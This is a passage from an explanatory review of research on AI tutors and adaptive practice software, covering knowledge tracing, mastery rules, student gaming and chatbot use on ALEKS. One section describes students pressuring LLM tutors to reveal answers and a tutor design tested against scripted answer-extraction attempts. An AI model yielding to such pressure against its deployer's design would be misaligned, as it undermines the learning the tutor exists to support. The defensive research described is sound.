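Other experiments found gains. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) gave 58 American high school students either a digital textbook on neuroscience or an AI version with adapted text, quizzes and feedback. Students with the AI version did better both immediately and three to seven days later, though the quizzes alone might explain this. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) had 334 university students read an economics text with or without a GPT-4 tutor. Students who could use the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read alone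 for the first ten minutes scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

In one of the more careful experiments, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool, while the other had only the web, Wikipedia and the library. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later difference fell just short of statistical significance. Students in the AI group admitted more often to breaking the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduced the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test.

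Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England. Students who took notes on two passages of text, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than students who had only the chatbot.

 The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, but a better model would not necessarily make a student write anything down.

### Tutors against practice software

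Schools that already use practice software need to know what a language model adds to it, and researchers have rarely tested this. None of the 42 student studies in Walker and colleagues' tables compares a language model tutor with a step-based system such as Cognitive Tutor. Schools can't rely on a vendor's older results to answer this either. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a finding by the curriculum reviewer EdReports that evidence for an established product rarely carries over to AI features added later.

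The nearest test is the single-class-period trial in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a mathematics practice site called NUMI and tried it with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. Every student got videos, problems, immediate feedback and a worked solution after a wrong answer. A random half also got an AI tutor, which offered help with the first step, led students through their mistakes and answered typed questions. Separately, the researchers required a random half of all students to get three correct answers in a row before moving on. A week later, everyone took a test with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic they had not.

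The tutor changed how students practised. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after a mistake. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer, so they got through fewer problems.

On the test a week later, the tutor made no clear difference overall. The most favorable result was on one of the two practised questions, among students under the three-in-a-row rule. Of those with the tutor, 40.2% answered it correctly, against 37.0% of those without. If the tutor had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. The main comparison in the researchers' analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), was instead between each student's results on practised and unpractised topics. On that measure,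 the tutor's estimated effect was near zero for students without the rule and too imprecise to interpret for students with it.

Oreopoulos and colleagues consider the results modest but encouraging, and note that the three-point gap is nearly as large as the benefit of the practice itself. The trial lasted only one class period, and the site ran slowly on the first days, which probably hurt the tutor more than the plain version. Still, this is a large experiment with a fair comparison, and it found a much smaller gain than the trials that compared a tutor with nothing.

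In the trial reported in *One Click Away*, the gains from Khanmigo were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. *Research Notes* describes a trial on the British platform Eedi, where students who chatted with Google's LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision went on to solve 66% of problems in the next topic, compared with 56% for students who got prewritten hints. That is the best result so far against prewritten help, but it comes from 165 students, and a person checked every message.

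### Liking and learning

Students in these experiments often prefer the AI tool, but their preference is a poor guide to what they learn. The table adds two experiments with American college students. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared feedback from AI with feedback from a human educator. Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation with one that began with encouragement and hints. All results are as Walker and colleagues report them.

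| Experiment | What students felt | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues | Both chatbots were easier and more engaging than search | Lowest scores with the text-only chatbot |
| Henze and colleagues | The chatbot was more enjoyable and effective than Excel | No significant difference |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | The chatbot was more helpful than taking notes | Lowest scores with the chatbot alone |
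| Zhao and colleagues | AI feedback was clearer and more motivating | Equivalent gains |
| Cao and colleagues | Gradual hints were more encouraging | Higher scores with immediate answers |
| Heldreth and colleagues | The AI version was a better experience | Higher scores with the AI version |

Students learned more from the tool they preferred only in the last row. One likely reason for the mismatch in the other rows is that a clear explanation makes the work feel easier, and students take ease as a sign of learning. Taking notes is more tiresome than asking a chatbot, but the effort may help students remember the material.

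Students also misjudge the size of the benefit. Contractor and Reyes asked the undergraduates who had worked without AI how much it would have raised their scores on the second test. Their average guess was 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9. Students who had used AI came close, guessing 3.0. Yet they had rated their own knowledge no higher than the other group did, even on the day they scored higher.

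Teachers' enthusiasm calls for the same caution. Administrators in Deer Valley repeated on camera what teachers had told them about Goblins, including "We have to have this." Accelerate quotes them and then warns that a tool people like does not necessarily improve learning. The district's data are not yet enough to determine whether Goblins improves learning.

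## Estimating what a student knows and when to move on

Students misjudge how much they have learned, so a tutor needs another way to decide when they can stop practising a skill. Cognitive Tutor and many other systems use Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which estimates the probability that a student knows each skill from their record of right and wrong answers. Albert Corbett and John Anderson added it to their programming tutor in the late 1980s because some students floundered even though the tutor worked well overall.

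### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, step by step

The method treats each skill as either known or unknown. A student can go from not knowing a skill to knowing it, but never back, so the model has no forgetting. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, define four probabilities for each skill, which developers estimate from the records of earlier students:

- **Initial knowledge:** the student already knows the skill before the first problem, for example from reading about it.
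- **Learning:** a student who does not know the skill learns it from one attempt.
- **Slip:** a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong anyway.
- **Guess:** a student who does not know the skill gets the step right anyway.

After each answer, the program first revises its estimate P that the student knows the skill:

After a right answer: P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

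After a wrong answer: P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

It then accounts for the chance that the student has just learned the skill by adding the product of the learning probability and (1 − the revised estimate).

Suppose the skill is subtracting a number from both sides of an equation, with initial knowledge 0.3, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2. Of 100 students, 30 know the skill, and 27 of those get the first step right. Of the 70 who don't know it, 14 guess correctly. So 27 of the 41 students who answer correctly know the skill, and a right answer raises the estimate from 0.30 to 27/41, or 0.66. One in ten of those who guessed correctly then learns the skill from the attempt, which brings the estimate to 0.69.

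| Right answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Third | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The usual mastery threshold is 0.95, so this student can move on after three right answers. If the third answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.63, and the student would have needed two more right answers to reach the threshold. The result depends heavily on the four probabilities. On true-or-false questions, for example, where the guess probability is 0.5, the same three right answers would raise the estimate only to 0.81.

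### Copied answers

Suppose the student copies all three answers from a classmate or a chatbot. The estimate still rises to 0.69, 0.92 and 0.98, and the program still moves the student on. But a copied answer is right whether or not the student knows the skill, so it is no evidence of knowledge. If copying teaches nothing, the chance that the student knows the skill is still 30%. Even if each copied answer taught as much as a real attempt, the chance would be only 49%.

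Hints inside the tutor do not cause this error. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, only the first attempt at each item counts, and programs usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. A student who asked for the bottom-out hint on all three problems would finish with an estimate of 0.11. A platform that puts a language model tutor beside its exercises needs to count help from the chat in the same way. If the tutor reveals a step in the chat and the platform records the student's next entry as an unaided right answer, the estimate of what the student knows will rise even though the student did not work out the step.

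### Badly defined skills and badly judged practice

Corbett and Anderson tested the method on 25 students who were learning the programming language Lisp. Everyone did at least 40 exercises, and the tutor then assigned more until its estimate for each of 35 rules reached 0.95. Students needed 1 to 49 extra exercises, with an average of 23. Those who needed more did worse on the quiz that followed, with a correlation of −0.44. If the estimates had been accurate, all the students should have been about equally ready for the quiz.

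Some of that correlation may have nothing to do with the student model. The quiz used a different programming environment, and students who learn quickly with a tutor may also study more effectively. Corbett and Anderson also identified two weaknesses in the model itself. First, it used the same four probabilities for every student. When they estimated the learning probabilities separately for each student, those who did well on the quiz had higher averages for both initial knowledge (0.63 against 0.49) and learning (0.53 against 0.48). With shared values, fast learners therefore tend to get more practice than they need, and slow learners tend to stop too early.

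The second weakness is that students may learn a different rule from the one on the developers' list of skills. Lisp lists can contain other lists, but the first exercises used only simple ones. Corbett and Anderson suspected that some students solved these with an everyday idea of a list, reached the threshold, and then struggled when lists appeared inside other lists. Similarly, an algebra student who practises only equations like 3x + 5 = 20 might learn to subtract the second number from the third, which fails on 20 = 5 + 3x. The estimate would be high even though the student had not learned the intended rule.

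Software can help redraw the list of skills, though not reliably. Karbasi regrouped questions into new skills using a language model's numerical representations of their wording. The new skills improved predictions of students' answers on two ASSISTments datasets and made them worse on a third.

### What 0.95 means

A threshold of 0.95 also has no fixed meaning outside the model it came from. Newer systems often use neural networks such as Deep Knowledge Tracing, which predict whether the next answer will be right instead of estimating whether the student knows the skill. With a slip probability of 0.1, even a student who knows the skill gets only 90% of answers right, so a well-calibrated prediction would never reach 0.95.

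In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) ran old practice records through six models to see which students would have moved on under each. With a threshold of 0.80 on ASSISTments data, students would have passed in 89% of cases under Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and 11% under Deep Knowledge Tracing. Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between strong and weak students. They could also hold back weak students, since those with the best earlier records reached the threshold up to 3.26 times as often as those with the worst.

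Replaying records cannot show what students would have learned from the extra practice. For that, Meng and colleagues cite a randomized study of ALEKS by Matayoshi and colleagues (2025), in which a stricter mastery rule modestly improved how much students remembered. The size of the improvement varied with the student and the subject. A vendor that replaces its student model therefore needs to set its threshold again and check how long the weakest students stay on each skill.

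### Wheel-spinning

Some students never reach the threshold. In *Wheel-Spinning*, Beck and Gong (2013) named this problem after a car stuck in snow with its wheels turning. They counted a student as wheel-spinning on a skill after ten practice opportunities without mastery, which they defined as three right answers in a row. By this measure, students were wheel-spinning in 31% of student-skill pairs in data from an algebra version of Cognitive Tutor and 38% in data from ASSISTments.

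Bayesian Knowledge Tracing cannot represent a student who is much less likely than others to learn a skill, because it gives everyone the same chance of learning it on each attempt. In the example above, that chance is 10%, so 76% of students should know the skill after ten attempts and 91% after 20. But a student who has never understood negative numbers may have almost no chance of learning a skill that depends on them. As long as that student keeps making mistakes, the estimated probability that they know the skill stays near 0.11, and the program keeps assigning the same kind of problem.

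One more problem is unlikely to help a student who has already failed 20 times. Global Learning Council's *Wheel Spinning* concludes that designers need a fallback for when repeated practice fails, and adds that wheel-spinning may be connected to gaming the system and other disengagement. A program could return the student to an earlier skill or alert the teacher. Either would require a limit on attempts, which a simple mastery rule does not have.

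### Language models as judges of what students know

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found an explicit student model in only 20 of 88 studies of language model tutors. The lack of one would matter less if a language model could work out what a student knows from a record of their work.

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, tested this on ASSISTments records from about 8,000 students. They gave Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, each student's earlier results and asked whether the next answer would be right. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Llama scored 0.69, or 0.77 after almost 200 hours of further training on such records. Deep Knowledge Tracing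 scored 0.83 after less than a minute of training. Without the extra training, Llama usually predicted a right answer and identified only 20% of the wrong ones.

Hooshyar and colleagues also checked whether each model's estimates moved in the right direction. In half of Llama's updates, the estimate fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one. Deep Knowledge Tracing made the same error in 41% of its updates, though the researchers describe it as stable and coherent by comparison. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with sensible probabilities almost never makes this error, which is an advantage when a teacher wants to know why the program is holding a student back.

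The study did not include Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, although many tutors in schools use it. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.57 on ASSISTments data from the same period, below even the untrained Llama. The two teams prepared their data differently, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that Bayesian Knowledge Tracing predicts better. Llama 3 8B is also far weaker than the models in current tutors, and it received only lists of right and wrong answers, without the student's written work.

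Other tests had similar results. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* that specialised models predicted students' answers better than several language models, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Most of the team works for Eedi, which runs a practice platform. Karbasi asked a language model to reason in words about a student's record before predicting the next answer, and its predictions were better than chance.

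A tutor must also use what it knows about a student. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from sessions in which a parent helped a child solve equations with an older tutoring system, and asked three language models to suggest what the parent should say. They then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the child's mistakes, the hints shown so far or the skills involved, and measured how much the suggestions changed. Only Llama 3 70B gave significantly different suggestions when the mistakes were missing. Removing anything else made no significant difference to any of the three models.

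This is weaker evidence than it seems, either way. Borchers and Shou ran 15 comparisons, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. But their test was hard to pass. They compared the change in a suggestion with the difference between suggestions drawn at random from all 75 moments, many of which involved other equations. A suggestion could change usefully without changing that much. A better test would use current models and have teachers judge whether the advice suits the particular mistake.

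The most worrying result for tutoring is that GPT-4.1 overestimated how likely students were to get the next step right in chemistry problems. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 remarks from ten students, most of them undergraduates, who spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. The students succeeded about 36% of the time. GPT-4.1's average prediction was 69% when it had only the student's last remark, and 83% when it also had the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. The extra information made the model more overconfident and barely improved its ability to tell which steps would go wrong.

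When Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue a student's thinking, it wrote much longer and tidier reasoning than the students did. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote a complete solution. The researchers compare this to the expert blind spot, in which people who know a subject well overlook what beginners find hard. A tutor with the same bias would withdraw help too soon. The prompts were deliberately minimal, and ten students are too few to show how common the problem is, so developers should make the same comparison with their own model and students.

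### Adaptive practice with a language model tutor

A language model can also contribute evidence to a separate student model. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month trial that taught Python to students in ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which encouraged them to try before it gave answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student to either a fixed sequence of problems, ordered from easy to hard within each module, or one that adapted to the student.

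Ordinary Bayesian Knowledge Tracing did not suit the course. Beginners' programs rarely work the first time, often because of a missing bracket or a typing error, so the method would have recorded repeated wrong answers and estimated that no student had mastered anything. The researchers instead estimated three things about each student in each module: starting level, speed of learning, and the highest level the student was likely to reach. A language model supplied much of the evidence. It counted how many of a student's attempts were serious, rather than just changes in spacing, and rated whether the student had used the chatbot to understand the problem or to get the answer. The software then simulated possible sequences of problems and chose the next problem's difficulty from four levels.

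On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher than the comparison group. Complete beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with the adaptive sequence completed about as many problems as the comparison group, but spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains the gain, but they cannot be sure because they did not assign engagement at random.

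This is the best evidence so far that a language model tutor benefits from a student model, because both groups used the same chatbot and students took the test without assistance. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. It excludes those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or followed a different version of the programme, and the researchers found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. The researchers equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, but that figure relies on general estimates of yearly progress in school, not on how quickly students learn Python.

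The trial does not show how much the language model's evidence contributed. No group had a sequence that adapted only to right and wrong answers, as in older tutors, and such a sequence might have done as well. The trial also did not test a mastery rule, because the software set the difficulty of the problems but did not decide when a student could stop. Homework in both groups usually required 15 problems per module.

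### A mastery rule with and without an AI tutor

The NUMI experiment in Tennessee tested a mastery rule that required three correct answers in a row. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned the AI tutor, the mastery rule and one of two topics independently, which produced eight groups within the same classrooms. Under the rule, a mistake reset the student's count, and students also had to watch at least a minute of the video. Students not under the rule could move on after trying one question. After three questions, the site showed them their score and let them choose whether to continue.

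Among students without the AI tutor, those under the rule completed 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and spent almost seven minutes longer on it. They were 29 percentage points more likely to answer three in a row correctly, but they did no better on the test a week later.

The extra practice may have been of poor quality. Students got only about 1.2 of the 4.6 additional questions right, which resembles wheel-spinning more than steady progress. They also had less class time left for the second exercise.

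A run of three right answers is also easier to get by luck than it sounds. A student who gets half the questions right has a one in eight chance of starting with three in a row, but about an even chance of getting three in a row at some point in ten questions. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing has the same problem. With the probabilities in the worked example, three right answers in a row bring its estimate above 0.95, however many mistakes came before.

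The AI tutor was meant to make the rule more useful, because students who cannot skip ahead have a reason to understand their mistakes. But any gain from combining the two was small and uncertain, and students with the tutor and the rule completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise than students with the rule alone.

The experiment tested mastery learning for only one class period, while schools normally use it over weeks and combine it with help from a teacher. Still, it shows that a platform can greatly increase the number of students who meet its definition of mastery without increasing what they remember. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest varying the types of question, asking for short explanations, and testing students again after a delay before counting a skill as mastered. If students take that later test without help, it would also reveal copied answers and forgetting,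 which Bayesian Knowledge Tracing cannot detect.

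## Gaming the system: getting through without learning

Gaming the system means using properties of the software to get through the work without learning the material. Students can do this because a tutor's hints and feedback contain the answer. Suppose the program asks what to subtract from both sides of 3x + 5 = 20. One student types 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in eight seconds, and the program marks the fifth answer right. Researchers call this rapid guessing. Another student clicks through three hints without reading them, reaches the bottom-out hint, and enters the answer it gives. Researchers call this hint abuse.

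Researchers first reported students gaming the system in 1973, when students worked at teletype terminals, as Baker recounts in *Gaming the System*. Across the tutoring systems studied by 2008, 10 to 40% of students gamed at least some of the time (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008, *Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*).

Patient students got through by gaming even when the program used a mastery rule. The rule should prevent this, because neither trick raises the program's estimate of what the student knows, and the program keeps assigning problems on the same skill. But in 2004, Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* that the tutor eventually ran out of new problems and reassigned old ones, and that teachers moved some students on so they would not fall too far behind the class.

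### What observers saw in five classrooms

The 2004 study also measured how much students gamed and how gaming related to what they learned. The researchers followed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 in five classrooms near a city in the northeastern United States. The students spent two class periods with a Cognitive Tutor lesson on scatterplots and took a test before and after it.

Two observers watched the students one at a time, for 20 seconds each, in an order fixed before class so that dramatic behaviour would not draw their attention. They watched out of the corner of an eye while appearing to look at somebody else. Each time, they recorded the first behaviour they saw, using six categories: working on the tutor, talking about the work, talking about something else, doing something else alone, inactivity, and gaming. They recorded gaming only when a student rapidly and systematically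 entered several wrong answers or help requests within the 20 seconds. The observers made 563 observations, about eight per student.

Students spent 82% of the time working or talking about the work. The table shows how they spent the rest. A correlation of −1 would mean that final test scores fell in a straight line as the behaviour increased, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Behaviour | Share of time | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with final test score |
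|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Doing something else alone | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically significant. It was about as strong as the correlation between the final test and what students knew beforehand (0.32), and it barely weakened, to −0.34, when the researchers adjusted for earlier test scores and general achievement.

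Students who gamed a lot also started out knowing less, which makes the harm from gaming harder to measure. The eight heaviest gamers averaged 8% on the first test and 44% on the second. The fairest comparison is with 24 students who started just as low, averaging 7%, but whom the observers never saw gaming. They averaged 68% on the second test. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight students in one group, chance alone would produce one that size about one time in ten.

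Lost time alone doesn't explain the gap well, because students spent far more class time chatting than gaming, yet chatting had a weaker link with test scores. Baker and his co-authors offered two explanations. Students who game might generally want to finish rather than to learn, and so learn less even when they are working properly. Or students might game on the steps they find hardest, and so skip the practice they need most. A student who chats still has to come back to the hard step.

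### How software detects gaming

Observers cannot sit in every classroom, so researchers built software to detect gaming from a tutor's logs. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* divides the methods into two classes. In one, experts write rules that describe gaming, and in the other, a program learns from examples labelled by human observers.

The learned detectors for Cognitive Tutor add up weighted features of each action, such as how long the student took, how many errors the student had already made on that step, and how likely the student was to know the skill. If the total passes a threshold, the action counts as gaming. During training, the weights are adjusted until the share of each student's actions counted as gaming matches the share that observers recorded in class as closely as possible. For the student who typed 1 to 5, the short pauses and the string of errors on one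 step would both raise the total.

A gaming detector trained in one setting may fail in another. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2005) found that their detector worked well on new groups of students but less well on new lessons, where the same trick can look different in the logs. Their 2008 version also worked on new lessons, but *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) still lists consistency across different samples of students as an unsolved problem.

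The 2008 detector also separated two kinds of gaming with different learning outcomes (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2008). Some students who game still do well on the test, most likely because they game on steps they already know. A student who already knows how to subtract 5 from both sides loses nothing by clicking through the hints to save typing, but a student who does it because negative numbers make no sense to them skips the step that could have taught them something. A student might also click straight to the bottom-out hint and then study it as a worked example, which can look like hint abuse in the logs. A tutor that punishes every fast click will therefore annoy some students who don't need correcting.

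Gaming can also mislead developers, who use old logs to estimate how quickly students learn and to judge which lessons work. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* warns that gaming in those logs can make teaching look more effective than it was.

### Students or lessons?

Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) tested 13 explanations for gaming. They gave questionnaires to about 100 students in each of two Cognitive Tutor studies and to more than 300 ASSISTments users, then compared the answers with how often detectors had flagged each student for gaming.

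The studies found little support for the most popular explanation, that students game because they want to finish rather than to learn. Of seven questions about this, only one had even a weak link with gaming. Teachers had also expected that link, but they were right that frustration was linked to gaming. In ASSISTments, students who found many items frustrating because they were too hard gamed more (a correlation of 0.23), while students who liked math class (−0.21) or thought they were good at math (−0.26) gamed less. In one of the Cognitive Tutor studies, students who said they try to finish whatever they begin also gamed less (−0.26). Anxiety was not linked to gaming.

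These links are real but small. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the differences in how much students game. The links also don't show what causes what, since repeated failure may lead a student both to dislike mathematics and to start gaming.

Lesson design seems to matter more. In a 2009 study, Baker's group listed 79 ways tutor lessons differ and looked for those associated with more gaming. The features they found explained 56% of the variance in gaming, more than five times as much as student differences had in any earlier study. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the research as a whole, and points to material that is too difficult or badly explained. This fits the questionnaire results, because hard, confusing lessons are also frustrating.

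With 79 candidate features, some will match the pattern of gaming by chance. One of the group's findings, that students gamed more in lessons that set problems without a story, also turned out to be wrong. In *Erratum*, Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues traced it to an analysis error. Students had gamed these lessons less than the amount of text would predict. A developer who had read only the original paper might have added stories to every problem without reducing gaming.

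### Remedies and the ways around them

Developers first tried to prevent gaming, or at least slow it, by removing the bottom-out hint or making students wait before each new hint. But without the bottom-out hint, a stuck student may have no way forward, and a delay holds up students who have read the first hint carefully and need the second. By 2008, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues had concluded that such changes made help less useful for students who didn't game, while those who did found new ways to do it, the kind of arms race the 2004 study had warned of.

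Delaying hints and feedback may still be worthwhile, since *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that it may have improved learning among students who game the system. The study also tested two game-like versions of the exercises. One helped students whether or not they tended to game the system, but the other left students who gamed it worse off.

#### Warnings and a public record

Walonoski and Heffernan, in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, tried three tools in ASSISTments in late 2005. Two were pop-up messages, one for guessing and one for hint abuse. A student got a guessing point for three wrong answers in a row on a step, and a hint-abuse point for asking for a bottom-out hint. Once a student had three points of either kind, the program showed a polite message at the next attempt or hint request. Finishing a whole problem without the behaviour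 took a point off. The third tool was a timeline of the student's actions, in green, yellow and red, that stayed on the screen where a passing teacher could see it.

Students mostly carried on after the pop-ups. The hint message appeared 1,664 times, and 88% of the time the student's next action was to ask for another hint. The guessing message appeared 2,262 times, and 92% of the time the student answered again. Walonoski and Heffernan considered both messages largely ineffective. That may be too harsh on the guessing message, because a student who stopped to think would also answer again, and about 45% of those answers were right. The rules were also crude, since three wrong answers in a row on three steps could equally come from an honest student who is lost.

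Walonoski and Heffernan tested all the tools together by switching them on for 57 students who had worked without them and off for 70 students who had worked with them. Gaming fell in both groups, from 6.2 points a day to 1.8 in the first and from 3.6 to 0.8 in the second. They emphasise that it fell by more points in the first group, though chance would produce such a difference about one time in 12. In proportion, however, gaming fell slightly more in the group that lost the tools, by 78% against 71%. Something else must explain most of the drop, perhaps the short sessions after the switch, which averaged about half an hour. The experiment did not measure learning.

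The ten teachers who answered a survey liked the timeline, and eight strongly agreed that it would help them assess students' progress. Its main use may be to show teachers which students to visit. But Baker notes in *Gaming the System* that when a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away.

#### Scooter the Tutor

In 2006, Baker's group added an animated character called Scooter the Tutor to a Cognitive Tutor lesson. When the detector judged that a student was gaming, Scooter looked increasingly displeased. If the student had got an answer that way, Scooter set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. These exercises made gaming less attractive, because it now led to more work, and gave students some of the practice they had missed.

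Students gamed less with Scooter, and those who received many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than students who game usually do. Scooter is the most convincing of the remedies because the researchers measured learning as well as behaviour. But the students who received many exercises were those the detector flagged most often, not a random sample, and the lesson lasted only about a week. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues themselves wrote in 2008 that such tools treat the symptoms of gaming and that students might well find ways to defeat them over time.

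### Pressing a language model for the answer

A student who wants the answer from a language model tutor has to ask for it instead of clicking a hint button three times. The student can keep asking, claim to have tried everything, or rephrase the question until a reply reveals some of the answer. Because the model's replies vary, a request that fails twice may work the third time, which rewards persistence.

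The best evidence on how often students do this comes from universities. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 conversations. Four optional tools designed to guide students with questions and hints supplied 400 of them, and the other 100 came from a computer science course where students could use an unrestricted assistant for all their work. GPT-5 rated each student message on a scale from seeking a solution to exploring the subject. Students were mainly seeking answers in 66.5% of conversations with the guided tools and 92% of conversations with the unrestricted assistant.

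The guided tools may have changed what students asked for, but the comparison cannot show this because the courses and the students differed. The 66.5% figure also makes students' use of the tools look worse than it was. One of the four tools quizzed students on past exam questions, so asking it for the next question and then for feedback was using it as intended.

A comparison of two guided tutors from the same biochemistry course is more useful for designers. One tutor asked questions but gave the answer when a student pressed for it. The other was supposed to reply only with guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Kobler and colleagues scored how students responded to hints, counting a demand for the answer as 1, ignoring the hint as 0.5, and taking it up as 0. The average was 0.16 with the flexible tutor and 0.33 with the strict one. Students used the strict tutor later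 in the semester, when they may have been more tired and closer to exams, so strictness is only one possible reason for the difference. Still, the result resembles what happened when developers removed bottom-out hints, and it suggests that refusing to give answers does not by itself make students want to work them out.

Detecting this behaviour requires software that reads conversations, since there are no hint clicks to count. GPT-5's ratings matched those of human raters fairly well for single exchanges, but much less well for whole conversations. It was poor at identifying students who brought in their assignments. It flagged 72% of conversations with the quiz tool as assignment work, while human raters found signs of it in 7%. A school that used such a detector to accuse students of cheating would mostly accuse students who had not cheated.

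### Tutors that withhold answers

Most developers instruct the model to guide students and not to solve problems for them. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that instructions alone are unreliable, because the same instructions have to keep the model friendly, accurate and unyielding at once, even when a student is frustrated.

In Pisan's tutor for university programming courses, ordinary software limits how much help the language model can give in each reply. The limit has eight levels, from encouragement to a complete solution. The software sets it from the student's record and never reads the student's messages, so students can't raise it by pleading. The language model then writes a reply within the limit. A separate program removes solution code, and a second language model checks risky replies before the student sees them. This restores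 much of the design of older tutors, including a student model and graded hints, but the replies are generated rather than written in advance.

The tutor passed Pisan's four tests, but the students in those tests were scripts. Some simulated honest learners who were stuck, and others simulated students trying to extract solutions. Nobody has yet measured whether real students learn more with the tutor. Pisan also counts excessive refusal as a failure, and allows the checking model to send back no more than 5% of replies to honest requests for help. If the tutor refuses too often, students will switch to an unguarded chatbot.

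### The chatbot in another tab

The strongest evidence that students take this outside route comes from the mathematics platform ALEKS. Its developers added no AI tutor or AI-written hints in the years after ChatGPT appeared, so any AI help had to come from outside the platform. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such help in ten years of ALEKS records in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

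The researchers could not see whether anyone used a chatbot, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. A graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen after November 2022, while the time on graph problems stayed the same.

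An analysis of 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025 found that students spent less time on word problems, relative to graph problems, after ChatGPT's release. Over the eleven quarters that followed, this time fell by 31% among high school students, 27% among college students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. Younger children do more of their work under adult supervision and have less freedom to open another site.

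Students might have worked faster because they had become more efficient. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues studied the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student may take. They analyzed 12.2 million response times from supervised and unsupervised tests. Time on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised ones.

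#### Did students learn less?

The researchers had far less data on this point. The placement test normally chooses questions based on how the student is doing, which would distort a comparison over time, so they used only the one question in every 30 that the program assigns at random. That left 6,698 answers from supervised tests between mid-2020 and the end of 2025. Many students take the test a second time after practising in ALEKS, and the analysis concentrated on this second attempt.

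The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over the eleven quarters, relative to graph problems. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so if students had been getting 80% right, a 25% fall would take the odds from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the same result as a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but for that the odds would have to fall by more than 60%.

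The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In the same example, that means anything from almost no change to a score of 69%. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in 27.

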